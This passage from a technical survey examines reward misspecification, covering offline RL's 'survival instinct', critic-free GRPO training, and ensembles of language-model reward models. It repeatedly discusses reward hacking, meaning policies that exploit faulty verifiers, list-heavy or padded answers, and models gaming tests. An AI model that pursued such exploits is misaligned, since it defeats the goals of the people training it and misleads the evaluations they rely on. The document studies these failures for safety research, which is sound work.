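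The insulin agent's proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, so the total cost rose and the true reward fell, without an abrupt shift. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Whether this is a failure depends on the patient, since someone who can easily afford the insulin might prefer the larger network's treatment.

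If the agent did have two critics, the result would show that taking their minimum does not always prevent a wrong reward from doing harm. It would not show whether the minimum reduced the harm, because Pan and colleagues did not train a matching agent with one critic. Measuring that would require training four agents, one for each combination of one or two critics and the right or wrong reward, and scoring them all by the true reward. The minimum might help by keeping the agent away from unfamiliar exploits, or do harm by removing estimation errors that happened to hide exploits from the agent. Experiments with almost no estimation error cannot show which effect is larger when the reward is wrong and the value estimates are also inaccurate.

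Fox and colleagues found a more dangerous fault in their own reward. It was the negative of a risk score, so every step gave the agent a negative reward. They point out that an agent could maximize its total reward by driving the patient's glucose to an unsafe level as quickly as possible, which would end the episode. They changed the reward to remove this incentive, adding a penalty of 100,000 for ending an episode this way. Among six simulated patients, the penalty cut the rate of catastrophic failures from 4.2 to 0.2 percent, though some of the earlier failures may have come from unstable training instead of the fault in the reward.

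### Training without a critic

Some methods for training language models have no critic, the best known being *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The AI company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a language model for mathematics. PPO needs a critic, or value network, that is typically as large as the language model being trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO needs less memory because it omits this network. DeepSeek also used GRPO for a later general-purpose model, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the method has no critic.

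GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt.
2. A grader, such as a program that checks the final result, gives each answer a reward r_i.
3. Each answer receives an *advantage*, A_i = (r_i − mean)/std, where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

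*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which the reward is 1 if a verifier finds the answer equivalent to the correct one, and 0 otherwise. If two answers in a group of eight pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two passing answers an advantage of 1.73 and the other six an advantage of −0.58. The group mean is a noisy measure of how well the model does on the prompt, but it contains no prediction about later states, so there is no bootstrapping. The method also never searches for the answer with the highest estimated value.

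Suppose one of the two passing answers is wrong and passes only because of a fault in the verifier. Its advantage is also 1.73, so training encourages the exploit as much as the correct solution. If all eight answers eventually use the exploit, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt provide no training signal against the exploit.

GRPO's objective does contain a minimum:

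min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i),

where ρ_i is the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and clip keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. At ε = 0.2, making a successful answer more than 20 percent likelier in one update earns nothing extra. This limits how fast the policy changes. It is not a minimum over value estimates, and it applies equally to a correct answer and an exploit with the same reward.

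The objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this training. Such a penalty can hold back an exploit, but how well it does so depends on its strength. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses this kind of penalty with a reward of the form

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable the answer truly is, s is a feature that earns reward without making the answer more acceptable, and α is the weight on q. The paper constructs a case in which training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked like a good predictor beforehand.

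For example, let α be 0.4, and suppose that before training 50 percent of answers are acceptable (q = 1, s = 0), 49 percent are plainly bad (both zero) and 1 percent are exploits (q = 0, s = 1). Their rewards are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The acceptable answers get far more reward than the rest, whose average reward is 0.012. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

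| Penalty strength λ | Average reward | Acceptable answers | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.21 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 84% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 86% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 48% | 52% |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

As the penalty weakens, the average reward keeps rising, while the share of acceptable answers rises at first and then falls sharply. The calculation is exact and uses no value estimates, so a minimum over critics would have no estimation error to correct. A minimum over several graders would help only if at least one of them did not reward s. GRPO would give somewhat different figures because it divides rewards by their spread within each group.

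The numbers in the table are invented. They illustrate how an exploit can take over without a critic, but they don't measure how often this happens in real language models. A laboratory's report of a model gaming its tests would help measure that only if it included the training method, because if the laboratory had used PPO, errors in the value network might have contributed to the gaming.

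## Offline agents trained on wrong rewards

Most of the experiments so far either kept the reward correct or left out pessimism. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained pessimistic agents on deliberately wrong rewards, and many of them did well. Some learned to keep a robot moving forward even though the reward penalized forward movement. This is the strongest evidence that pessimism can protect an agent against a bad reward, but the protection depends on the agent's training data.

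### Sixteen thousand agents

Li and colleagues replaced the reward in every transition of recorded datasets with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negation of the true reward. They trained agents on the altered data and scored them by the true reward. For comparison, they trained other agents on the true reward or by *behaviour cloning*, which imitates the recorded actions. They trained about 16,000 agents, including tuning runs.

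The experiments used five algorithms. Two of them, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic and train the critic to give the policy low values that still roughly fit the data. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) lowers the value estimates for actions outside the data. Implicit Q-Learning has no explicit pessimism but keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The decision transformer predicts which action would come next in a record with a given return, and has no pessimistic component.

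Fifteen of the datasets came from D4RL. They cover three simulated robots, the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker2d and the halfcheetah, with five sources of data for each. "Medium" data come from a mediocre policy, and "medium-replay" data from many different policies. An episode ends early if the hopper or walker2d falls, whereas halfcheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps. These are some of ATAC's average scores over ten random seeds, where 100 is expert level:

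| Dataset | Recorded policy | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
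| halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On hopper-medium, every wrong reward led to a score above 91, about twice the score of the policy that collected the data. In that dataset, the longer an episode lasted, the higher its score.

The wrong rewards even beat the true one there, but the comparison is not quite fair because Li and colleagues removed, for the wrong rewards, the transitions in which the hopper or walker2d falls. When they also removed these transitions for the true reward, ATAC's score rose from 5.6 to 18.8 on hopper-random, closing most of the gap to the zero reward, and to 88.1 on hopper-medium. It is more surprising that the wrong rewards did so little harm than that they seemed to help.

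The medium-replay datasets show the limits better. On the hopper version, ATAC lost between a quarter and a half of its score when the reward was wrong, though it still did far better than imitation. PSPI's results suggest that the loss was in forward speed. Its hopper stayed up for all 1,000 steps of every test episode with either reward, but it scored 31.0 with the negated reward and 101.4 with the true one, so the difference must be mostly speed. The data contained several ways to stay upright, and only the true reward favoured the fast ones.

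On halfcheetah, where no episode ends early, agents trained on wrong rewards at best roughly matched imitation in most cases. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC's score fell by about half.

On three walker2d datasets where CQL scored between 74 and 109 with the true reward, it scored between −0.2 and 28 with wrong rewards. The wrong rewards may not have caused this, because CQL's scores also dropped sharply with the true reward once Li and colleagues removed the falls, for example from 81.4 to 2.1 on walker2d-medium. They suspect that training becomes unstable without those final transitions. On walker2d-expert, CQL scored about 108 with every reward.

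The decision transformer, which uses no pessimism, scored between 62 and 64 on hopper-medium whatever reward it was trained on. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because it does not explicitly maximize returns. Similar scores across rewards are therefore not enough to show that pessimism protected an algorithm from a wrong reward.

Li and colleagues also used the true reward to tune pessimism. For each dataset and each training reward, they tried up to four settings of the parameters that control pessimism, kept the one with the best true score over two seeds, and reported its results on ten new seeds. A designer who had only the wrong reward could not choose the setting this way, so the table shows what pessimism can achieve when someone who knows the true reward adjusts it. Two is also a small number of seeds. On hopper-medium-expert with random rewards, PSPI averaged 101.1 on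 the tuning seeds and 58.8 on the new ones.

### Goals that end the recording

The other fifteen datasets came from Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. A scripted controller attempted each task 110 times, 100 of them with noise added to its actions. The trained agents were then tested on new goals. In the peg insertion task, imitation succeeded 58 percent of the time, ATAC with the true reward 82 percent, and ATAC with wrong rewards 83 to 92 percent. In the bin picking task, imitation succeeded 72 percent of the time and ATAC only 41 percent, even with the true reward.

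The negated reward is an especially hard test here. Li and colleagues scaled the true reward to lie between −1 and 0, so negating it rewards the agent for every step before it finishes the task. An agent that maximized this negated reward without restriction would never insert the peg.

The agents completed the task despite the wrong rewards because of how the recorded attempts ended. Li and colleagues marked success as a final state where the agent can stay forever, and cut off failed attempts after 500 steps. A pessimistic agent places a low value on what follows a cut-off because the data do not show it. The original environment does not mark success this way and runs every attempt for 500 steps, so its data generally lack this advantage.

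For example, an agent in a small grid world has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. The true reward is +1 for the key, −1 for lava and −0.01 for any other action. The dataset has 100 identical episodes in which the agent takes the best route to the key and 400 identical episodes in which it runs into lava. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there for the remaining steps.

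Behaviour cloning copied the most common behaviour in the data and ended up in the lava, with a return of −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), whose guarantee covers only the recorded reward, reached the key when trained on each of the four rewards and achieved the best possible true return, 0.92.

This version of PEVI assigns a very low floor value to any state from which the data contain no further action at that time step. The negated reward is +1 for lava and −1 for the key. If the floor is −10, the lava route is worth about 1 − 10 = −9, because the recording stops at the lava, while the route to the key is worth −0.92. The agent therefore goes to the key, although lava has the higher reward. If the recordings had continued for all 20 steps after the agent touched lava, the floor would not apply, and the agent would choose the lava.

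### The constraint inside pessimism

Li and colleagues call this tendency to remain where the data continue a *survival instinct*. To define it, they use the *data support*, the set of states and actions that occur in the data with positive probability. Let C(π) be the expected number of steps that policy π spends outside the support, with later steps discounted, and let J_p(π) be its discounted return under the proxy reward. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

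maximize J_p(π) subject to C(π) = 0,

even though nobody programmed the constraint into it.

The proof rests on a property they call *admissibility*. An algorithm is admissible if its policy has low regret under the recorded reward and also under every other reward that matches it on the data, however that reward behaves elsewhere, down to some very low value −R. They prove this for ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms. One of the rewards in question subtracts a large amount λ for each step outside the support. Let π† be the best policy under the proxy that never leaves the support, π̂ the learned policy and E the bound on its regret. Since π† never pays the penalty,

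J_p(π†) − [J_p(π̂) − λC(π̂)] ≤ E.

Rearranging gives

C(π̂) ≤ [E + J_p(π̂) − J_p(π†)]/λ.

In this simplified form of their argument, if leaving the data could gain at most 10 under the proxy, λ is 1,000 and E is negligible, the agent spends at most 0.01 steps outside the data in expectation. Setting λ to zero shows that π̂ earns at least as much proxy reward as π†, up to E. So pessimism restricts where the agent can pursue the wrong reward, but the agent still pursues it as far as the data allow.

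### Positive data bias

Whether this restriction helps depends on which policies remain. Li and colleagues say that data have a *positive bias* for a class of proxy rewards if, for every proxy in the class, all solutions to the constrained problem are good under the true reward. More precisely, the data are 1/ε-positively biased if every policy that solves the constrained problem to within δ, for any proxy in the class, has a true return within ε + O(δ) of the best, so a smaller ε means a stronger bias.

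Their main theorem assumes that the data cover the best policy and are 1/ε-positively biased, and that the algorithm is pessimistic enough. Then, with high probability,

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι),

where J_R is the true return, π* is the best policy, and ι shrinks as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. The probability of leaving the support is similarly small. Li and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning is "doubly robust", meaning that it can find a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias.

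Data recorded from an optimal policy are the extreme case. An agent can stay within such data only by acting optimally, so it will do so whatever reward it is trained on. This fits the good results on halfcheetah-expert, though imitation works there too. *Length bias* is more interesting because it can occur in data from bad policies. Data have this bias when the policies that can stay within them for a long time also have high true returns, as with a hopper whose episodes end when it falls.

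Another sufficient condition applies when the reward is wrong only in unfamiliar states. If the proxy differs from the true reward by at most ε₁ at each step on the data, then ε = 2ε₁/(1 − γ), however wrong the proxy is elsewhere. For ε₁ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, ε is 2, compared with a maximum return of 100 for rewards between 0 and 1. In Lavaland, the designer's training map contained no lava, so an agent that stayed within data from that map would avoid lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not run that test. In such cases, pessimism about unfamiliar states does protect against misspecification, because the proxy is wrong in the same states where value estimates are unreliable.

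Each policy's misspecification M, from the earlier decomposition, is the same as before, but the policies whose M is badly inflated relative to the best policy's now fall outside the data. The agent never detects that its reward is wrong. If the designer had wanted the hopper to lie down, training on the same data with a zero reward would still have produced a hopper that stays up.

Li and colleagues warn that a dataset's bias can also work against what the user wants, so that even the correct reward would not lead to the right behaviour. They mention the gender and racial biases in existing data, which they say relabelling with a different reward cannot easily correct. Although a positively biased dataset protects against some mistakes in the reward, improving the reward may not fix an agent trained on a negatively biased one.

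"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" proposes measuring a dataset's bias by training agents on zero, random and negated rewards. The estimate is J*/(J* − J_min), where J* is an estimate of the best return and J_min is the lowest true return obtained with these rewards. If the best score is 100, ATAC's results give 11.8 for hopper-medium and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert. This is a useful check on a benchmark, because an algorithm may score well on hopper-medium without using the reward. But it requires the true reward for scoring, so designers who lack that reward can't use it to determine whether their data are safe.

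### Putting the missing information into the data

The robot experiments contain more information about what the designer wanted than the altered rewards suggest. Li and colleagues removed falls from the hopper data, which required knowing that falling was bad. They did so because an agent could otherwise fall and still stay within the data's support.

Li and colleagues also made deliberate use of this in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks with a reward for the task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a non-zero cost and trained ATAC on the rest, using a reward that left out safety. The agent stayed within the cost limit on 9 of 16 datasets. The best specialized safety algorithm for each task, which was trained on all the data and given the limit, did so on 7. But on tasks that involved driving in a circle, ATAC's cost reached up to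 six times the limit. The results are preliminary, with three seeds per dataset.

This is a remedy for a reward that omits something important, at least where the designer can recognize the bad transitions. Choosing the data replaces writing a correct reward, and may be easier. For example, a hospital might find it easier to exclude records of dangerous treatment than to decide how many points to deduct for each complication.

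### Data that leave the choice open

Others had noticed earlier that offline benchmarks were insensitive to the reward. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) looked for tasks in which a reward of zero or a constant would not be enough to train a good agent. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) reported a detailed comparison in which they replaced every reward in a dataset with zero or with the dataset's average reward. They trained the agents by *advantage-weighted regression*, a method that imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well.

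On halfcheetah-medium, the agent's return was 4,096 when it was trained with the true reward, 3,984 with the average reward and 3,898 with zero reward. On hopper-medium, the average reward did slightly better than the true one. In a maze, the score fell from 134.6 with the true reward to 30.5 with the average and 34.5 with zero. The maze data came from a ball travelling between randomly chosen places, so they didn't show which place mattered.

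Shin and colleagues attribute the results on expert data to imitation, since many offline algorithms behave much like behaviour cloning. They show that advantage-weighted regression reduces to behaviour cloning when the reward is zero. Imitation cannot explain the later results on hopper-medium, where ATAC far outperformed both the policy that collected the data and a behaviour-cloned copy of it, so the survival instinct is a separate finding. Shin and colleagues used three seeds and did not try negated rewards.

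They also built tasks in which the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the reward. One dataset held 1,000 random episodes of a cart with a pole attached, each 200 steps long. They used preferences between short clips to learn one reward for spinning the pole clockwise and another for spinning it counter-clockwise. In the data, the pole spun in view in each direction for about 72 steps per episode. The agent trained to spin it clockwise did so for 128 steps, and the agent trained to spin it counter-clockwise did so for 190. The data covered both behaviours well, so pessimism would give an agent with the wrong reward no reason to avoid spinning the pole the wrong way.

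Researchers usually want offline data to be as varied as possible, since variety improves the best policy an agent can learn with a correct reward. Li and colleagues point out that variety also gives an agent trained on a wrong reward more behaviors to choose from. A designer who doubts the reward may do better with narrower data, though this limits how good the learned policy can be.

### Leaving the data and disagreeing about it

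The theorem concerns penalties for leaving the data. Taking a minimum over critics penalizes disagreement among them, which is equivalent when the ensemble is broad enough. Li and colleagues show this for a version of MOReL, an algorithm that learns models of the environment, including the reward. It treats a state and action as known only if all models that fit the data nearly agree about them. For any action outside the data, changing only a fitting model's predicted reward for that action produces another model that fits equally well. The two models disagree about the action, so the algorithm treats it as unknown.

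A few neural networks are a much smaller set than all the models that fit the data. An and colleagues showed that critics with similar gradients can agree about actions outside the data, in which case taking the minimum hardly penalizes those actions. Even when the critics disagree, the penalty may be too small. If an action outside the data would gain 10 under the proxy reward and two critics differ by 4, their minimum is only 2 below their average, so the agent still takes the action. The theorem requires a penalty large enough to outweigh any such gain.

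Inside the data, disagreement between critics can be the more cautious criterion. A single record of an exploit puts it in the data, but critics may still disagree about an action they have seen only once. In the grid world, by contrast, the penalty for uncertainty favors the lava route. PEVI's penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so it is half as large along the lava route, with 400 records, as along the route to the key, with 100. Only the low value after the recording stopped kept the agent out of the lava.

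Li and colleagues did not vary the number of critics, and An and colleagues trained their large ensembles on the correct reward, so neither set of results shows whether taking a minimum over critics would by itself produce the survival instinct. That seems plausible for an ensemble whose critics disagree strongly outside the data, and less so for two critics.

The field's terminology can make the evidence on wrong rewards look broader than it is. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes offline reinforcement learning as a "proxy-hacking game" that pessimistic algorithms partially solve, but the proxy there is the learned value function, not a misspecified reward.

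### Agents that gather their own data

These results depend on a fixed boundary, which an online agent lacks however many critics it has. Once the agent tries an action, that action enters its data and the constraint no longer excludes it. Li and colleagues therefore say that online learning needs a reward that is aligned with the true one globally, not only on the recorded data.

Online methods also tend to raise the value estimates of uncertain actions so that the agent will try them, which is the standard strategy according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains that trying an action corrects an overestimate of its value. But if the reward is wrong, the correction only moves the estimate towards the action's value under the proxy reward.

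The true hopper reward includes a bonus of 1 for every step the hopper stays up, and negating the reward turns that bonus into a penalty. An online agent trained on the negated reward could reduce the total penalty by falling over at once and ending the episode, much as Fox and colleagues' glucose controller could gain by ending its episodes early. Li and colleagues trained no online agents, so this is an inference from the reward formula. Their offline agent stayed up because its data contained no falls.

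A boundary that training cannot move might carry over to language models. Their training often includes a soft version of such a boundary, a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies another soft version to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its prediction error is large for unusual answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of that error from their scores. The method assumes that the reward model is roughly right about typical answers, which resembles the condition that the proxy be accurate on the data.

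Such a boundary must exclude the exploits before optimization begins. The reference model in the earlier calculation did not exclude them, because 1 percent of its answers were already exploits.

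## Ensembles of learned reward models

All the critics in an ensemble train on the same reward, so no rule for combining them can correct errors in that reward. Each member of a reward model ensemble produces its own reward, so taking the minimum over the members can remove errors they do not share. Reward model ensembles are therefore the closest test of whether conclusions about several critics extend to several proxies. Researchers have run this test on language models many times since 2022, and the results depend heavily on who supplied the labels and who judged the outcome.

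### Fitting a reward model

A reward model begins as an ordinary language model. Developers train it on a large body of text (*pretraining*), replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and then train it on people's comparisons of answers (*fine-tuning*). If people preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, fine-tuning lowers the loss

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula turned into a training objective. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

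The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing the loss. Taking a minimum over several reward models, as over several handwritten proxies, requires a common zero point. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) provides one by adding a small multiple of (r(y⁺) + r(y⁻))² to the loss, which pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

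Reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds share much of the error caused by too little data. If they start from the same pretrained model, they also inherit its tendency to learn some things more easily than others.

The members of an ensemble also share any systematic errors in the labels they are trained on. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, describe a case from earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues, who collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries. The resulting language model copied the opening sentences of each article. Ziegler and colleagues thought that raters, who were under time pressure, preferred copied sentences because these were quick to check for accuracy. An ensemble trained on those comparisons would have learned to reward copying, however many models it contained.

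### Overoptimization with a simulated true reward

Measuring overoptimization requires the true reward of many thousands of answers, and human judgements on that scale are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaces the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the *gold* model. This model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models on 90 percent of these labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

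They optimized either by reinforcement learning with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, where the proxy picks its favourite among n answers. To measure how far this moved the language model from its starting point, they used the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score was close to

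R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and then used it to predict results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than guessing. Much of the error was statistical, since four times as many comparisons helped a great deal, while training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one changed nothing. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out.

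Random noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training comparisons. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. An ensemble can therefore prevent the fall only if its members make different errors on answers unlike any in their training data.

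In this design, the labels are always correct because the gold model that supplies them also defines the true reward. A proxy can be wrong if it has seen too few comparisons or is too small to imitate the gold model, but not because of label errors. Gao and colleagues call the absence of such errors the main limitation of their work. The design cannot reproduce a second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between what raters choose and what people actually want.

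### Five reward models and one gold model

Coste and colleagues used almost the same design to test ensembles. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and five proxies of the same size trained on those labels. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, depending on the experiment. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the five scores. Suppose all five members give answer A a score of 2, while one member gives answer B a score of 9 and the other four give it 1:

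| Rule | Reward | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of the scores | 2 | 2.6 |
| Worst case | lowest score | 2 | 1 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | average − λ × variance, with λ = 0.5 | 2 | −2.5 |

The mean prefers B because a single member overrates it, and the other two rules prefer A.

With best-of-n sampling over as many as 12,500 answers, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization. All three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent over the average single model. Under PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty (strength 0.01) for moving away from the starting model. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the final score considerably. Increasing the ensemble from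 three models to four improved results noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little.

Human raters often disagree, so Coste and colleagues repeated the experiments with a random 25 percent of the labels reversed. The benefit of an ensemble under best-of-n sampling then grew to about 75 percent, although averaging the members' rewards now led to overoptimization. Random reversals are a statistical problem. The kind of answer that the gold model prefers still wins three comparisons out of four, so a proxy would learn the right ranking with enough data. More data would not have helped if the reversals had all favoured longer answers.

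The five networks in the ensemble trained on the same reversed labels, so the ensemble helped only because they fitted those labels differently. Coste and colleagues observed these differences in the variance of the networks' scores. Under PPO with reversed labels, the variance rose to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy trained on the mean score, but only to about 1.2 times when it trained on the uncertainty-weighted score. Without a variance penalty, therefore, the policy drifted towards answers that some networks overrated and others did not. Training on the minimum of the networks' scores should guard against this error, and it did in these experiments.

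The same gold model labelled the data and scored the outcome, so the results concern statistical error and the limits of small proxies, and do not test misspecification. Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar test with a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters and proxies of 1.3 billion. To save computation, they also tried a single network with three separate last layers instead of three networks. This too countered the fall in the gold score they saw with an ordinary reward model. Three last layers on one network can hardly disagree about much, so their success suggests that a simulated gold model may not be a demanding test.

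### Twenty-five reward models and human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. An ensemble consisted of either five models with different pretraining or five that shared their pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

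The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary test data. The largest ones agreed with the human choice between two summaries 71.4 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across models. But two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time when picking the best of 16 answers. Models rated a pick more favourably when they shared pretraining with the model that chose it, which suggests that they also shared errors.

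Eisenstein and colleagues then used best-of-n sampling to pick summaries and compared them with summaries from the model before optimization. With a single reward model of the largest size, the picked summary won 85.3 percent of the time. Averaging five reward models with different fine-tuning raised this to 87.3 percent, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90 percent. Compared with the single model, the second ensemble reduced the cases in which the picked summary did not win by about a third.

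A larger T5 model judged these contests. It was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles and may have shared their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. For summaries, PaLM 2's ratings confirmed the advantage of ensembles whose members were pretrained differently. For the assistant, PaLM 2 rated both kinds of ensemble above single models, but its ratings of the two kinds did not differ significantly. When the policy was trained by reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's ratings showed more reward hacking than the T5 model's did.

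The minimum did worse overall than the mean, the median, or the mean minus one standard deviation, although the differences were small. The more cautious rules did slightly better on summaries when the reward models were small. Small models have more member-specific error, so a minimum should help them most.

### What every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the answers themselves after reinforcement learning. They found several changes that all the members of an ensemble counted as improvements:

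- About 8 percent of the assistant's answers in the human comparisons contained lists. After training on the ensemble's reward, the share was about 50 percent, and it was just as high after training on three of the five members alone.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post.
- In the third task, news summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

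Disagreement within the ensemble does not reveal any of these three failures, but they probably have different causes. Lists were as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones, so there is no sign that the raters favoured them. The reward models seem to have extrapolated in the same wrong direction from comparisons that contained few lists. If so, this is a shared statistical error, and more comparisons that include answers with lists might correct it.

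It is less clear why the reward models favor longer summaries. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so the labels contain a weak preference for length. Either the raters liked the extra detail and the models exaggerated that preference, or the raters were biased toward length and the models learned the bias accurately.

The news summaries come closest to misspecification. A short summary without numbers contains little that could contradict the article, so a model that measures factual consistency may be right to score it highly, but nothing rewards the summary for being informative. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes this situation, in which every proxy omits the same attribute. Ensembles brought relatively small gains on this task, and varying their members' pretraining made little difference.

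*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains under a proxy reward carry over to the true reward if the two rewards are close on average over the starting model's answers. It also derives how fast the average of an ensemble converges as members are added. But averaging over more members does not remove an error that they all share, such as overrating lists.

### Why the two studies disagree

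Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization under best-of-n sampling, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Diversity does not explain the difference, because Coste and colleagues got the better result with reward models that shared their pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the weaker kind of ensemble. The amount of search does not explain it either, at least in best-of-n sampling, where Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers and Eisenstein and colleagues at most 64.

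The most likely explanation is the choice of scorer. If Coste and colleagues' gold model happened to score answers with lists higher, it would have labelled them as better, the proxies would have correctly learned to score them higher too, and the gold model would then have given the resulting answers high scores. The bias towards lists would have counted as part of the true reward. Eisenstein and colleagues could notice the lists because they read the answers and compared them with what people had preferred.

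The two studies also trained their policies differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained every policy until it roughly converged, at several strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They point out that Coste and colleagues followed the scores during a single run, so a policy at a given distance from the starting model might still have had room to improve its reward. The tasks and models differed too, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time. One way to do so would be to repeat Coste and colleagues' experiments with a known bias in the labels, such as a length bonus, and score the outcome without the bias.

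*UMM-RM* falls between the two designs, since its reward models and the larger model that scored them all trained on human comparisons. On one set of comparisons about helpfulness, a single reward model agreed with people 44.6 percent of the time, which is below chance. Ensembles of four reached 55.0 percent with the mean, 54.8 percent with the worst case and 54.6 percent with the uncertainty-weighted rule. As in Eisenstein and colleagues' results, using an ensemble mattered much more than the rule for combining its scores. Because the scoring model learned from the same people as the reward models, it could not reveal a bias in those people's choices.

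### How well disagreement tracks error

The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules work only if members disagree about the answers they score incorrectly. Gleave and Irving tested whether members do this before either of the larger studies. They fine-tuned several copies of one pretrained model on comparisons of summaries. They trained each copy on a random half of the comparisons, with double weight, which should have made the members more diverse.

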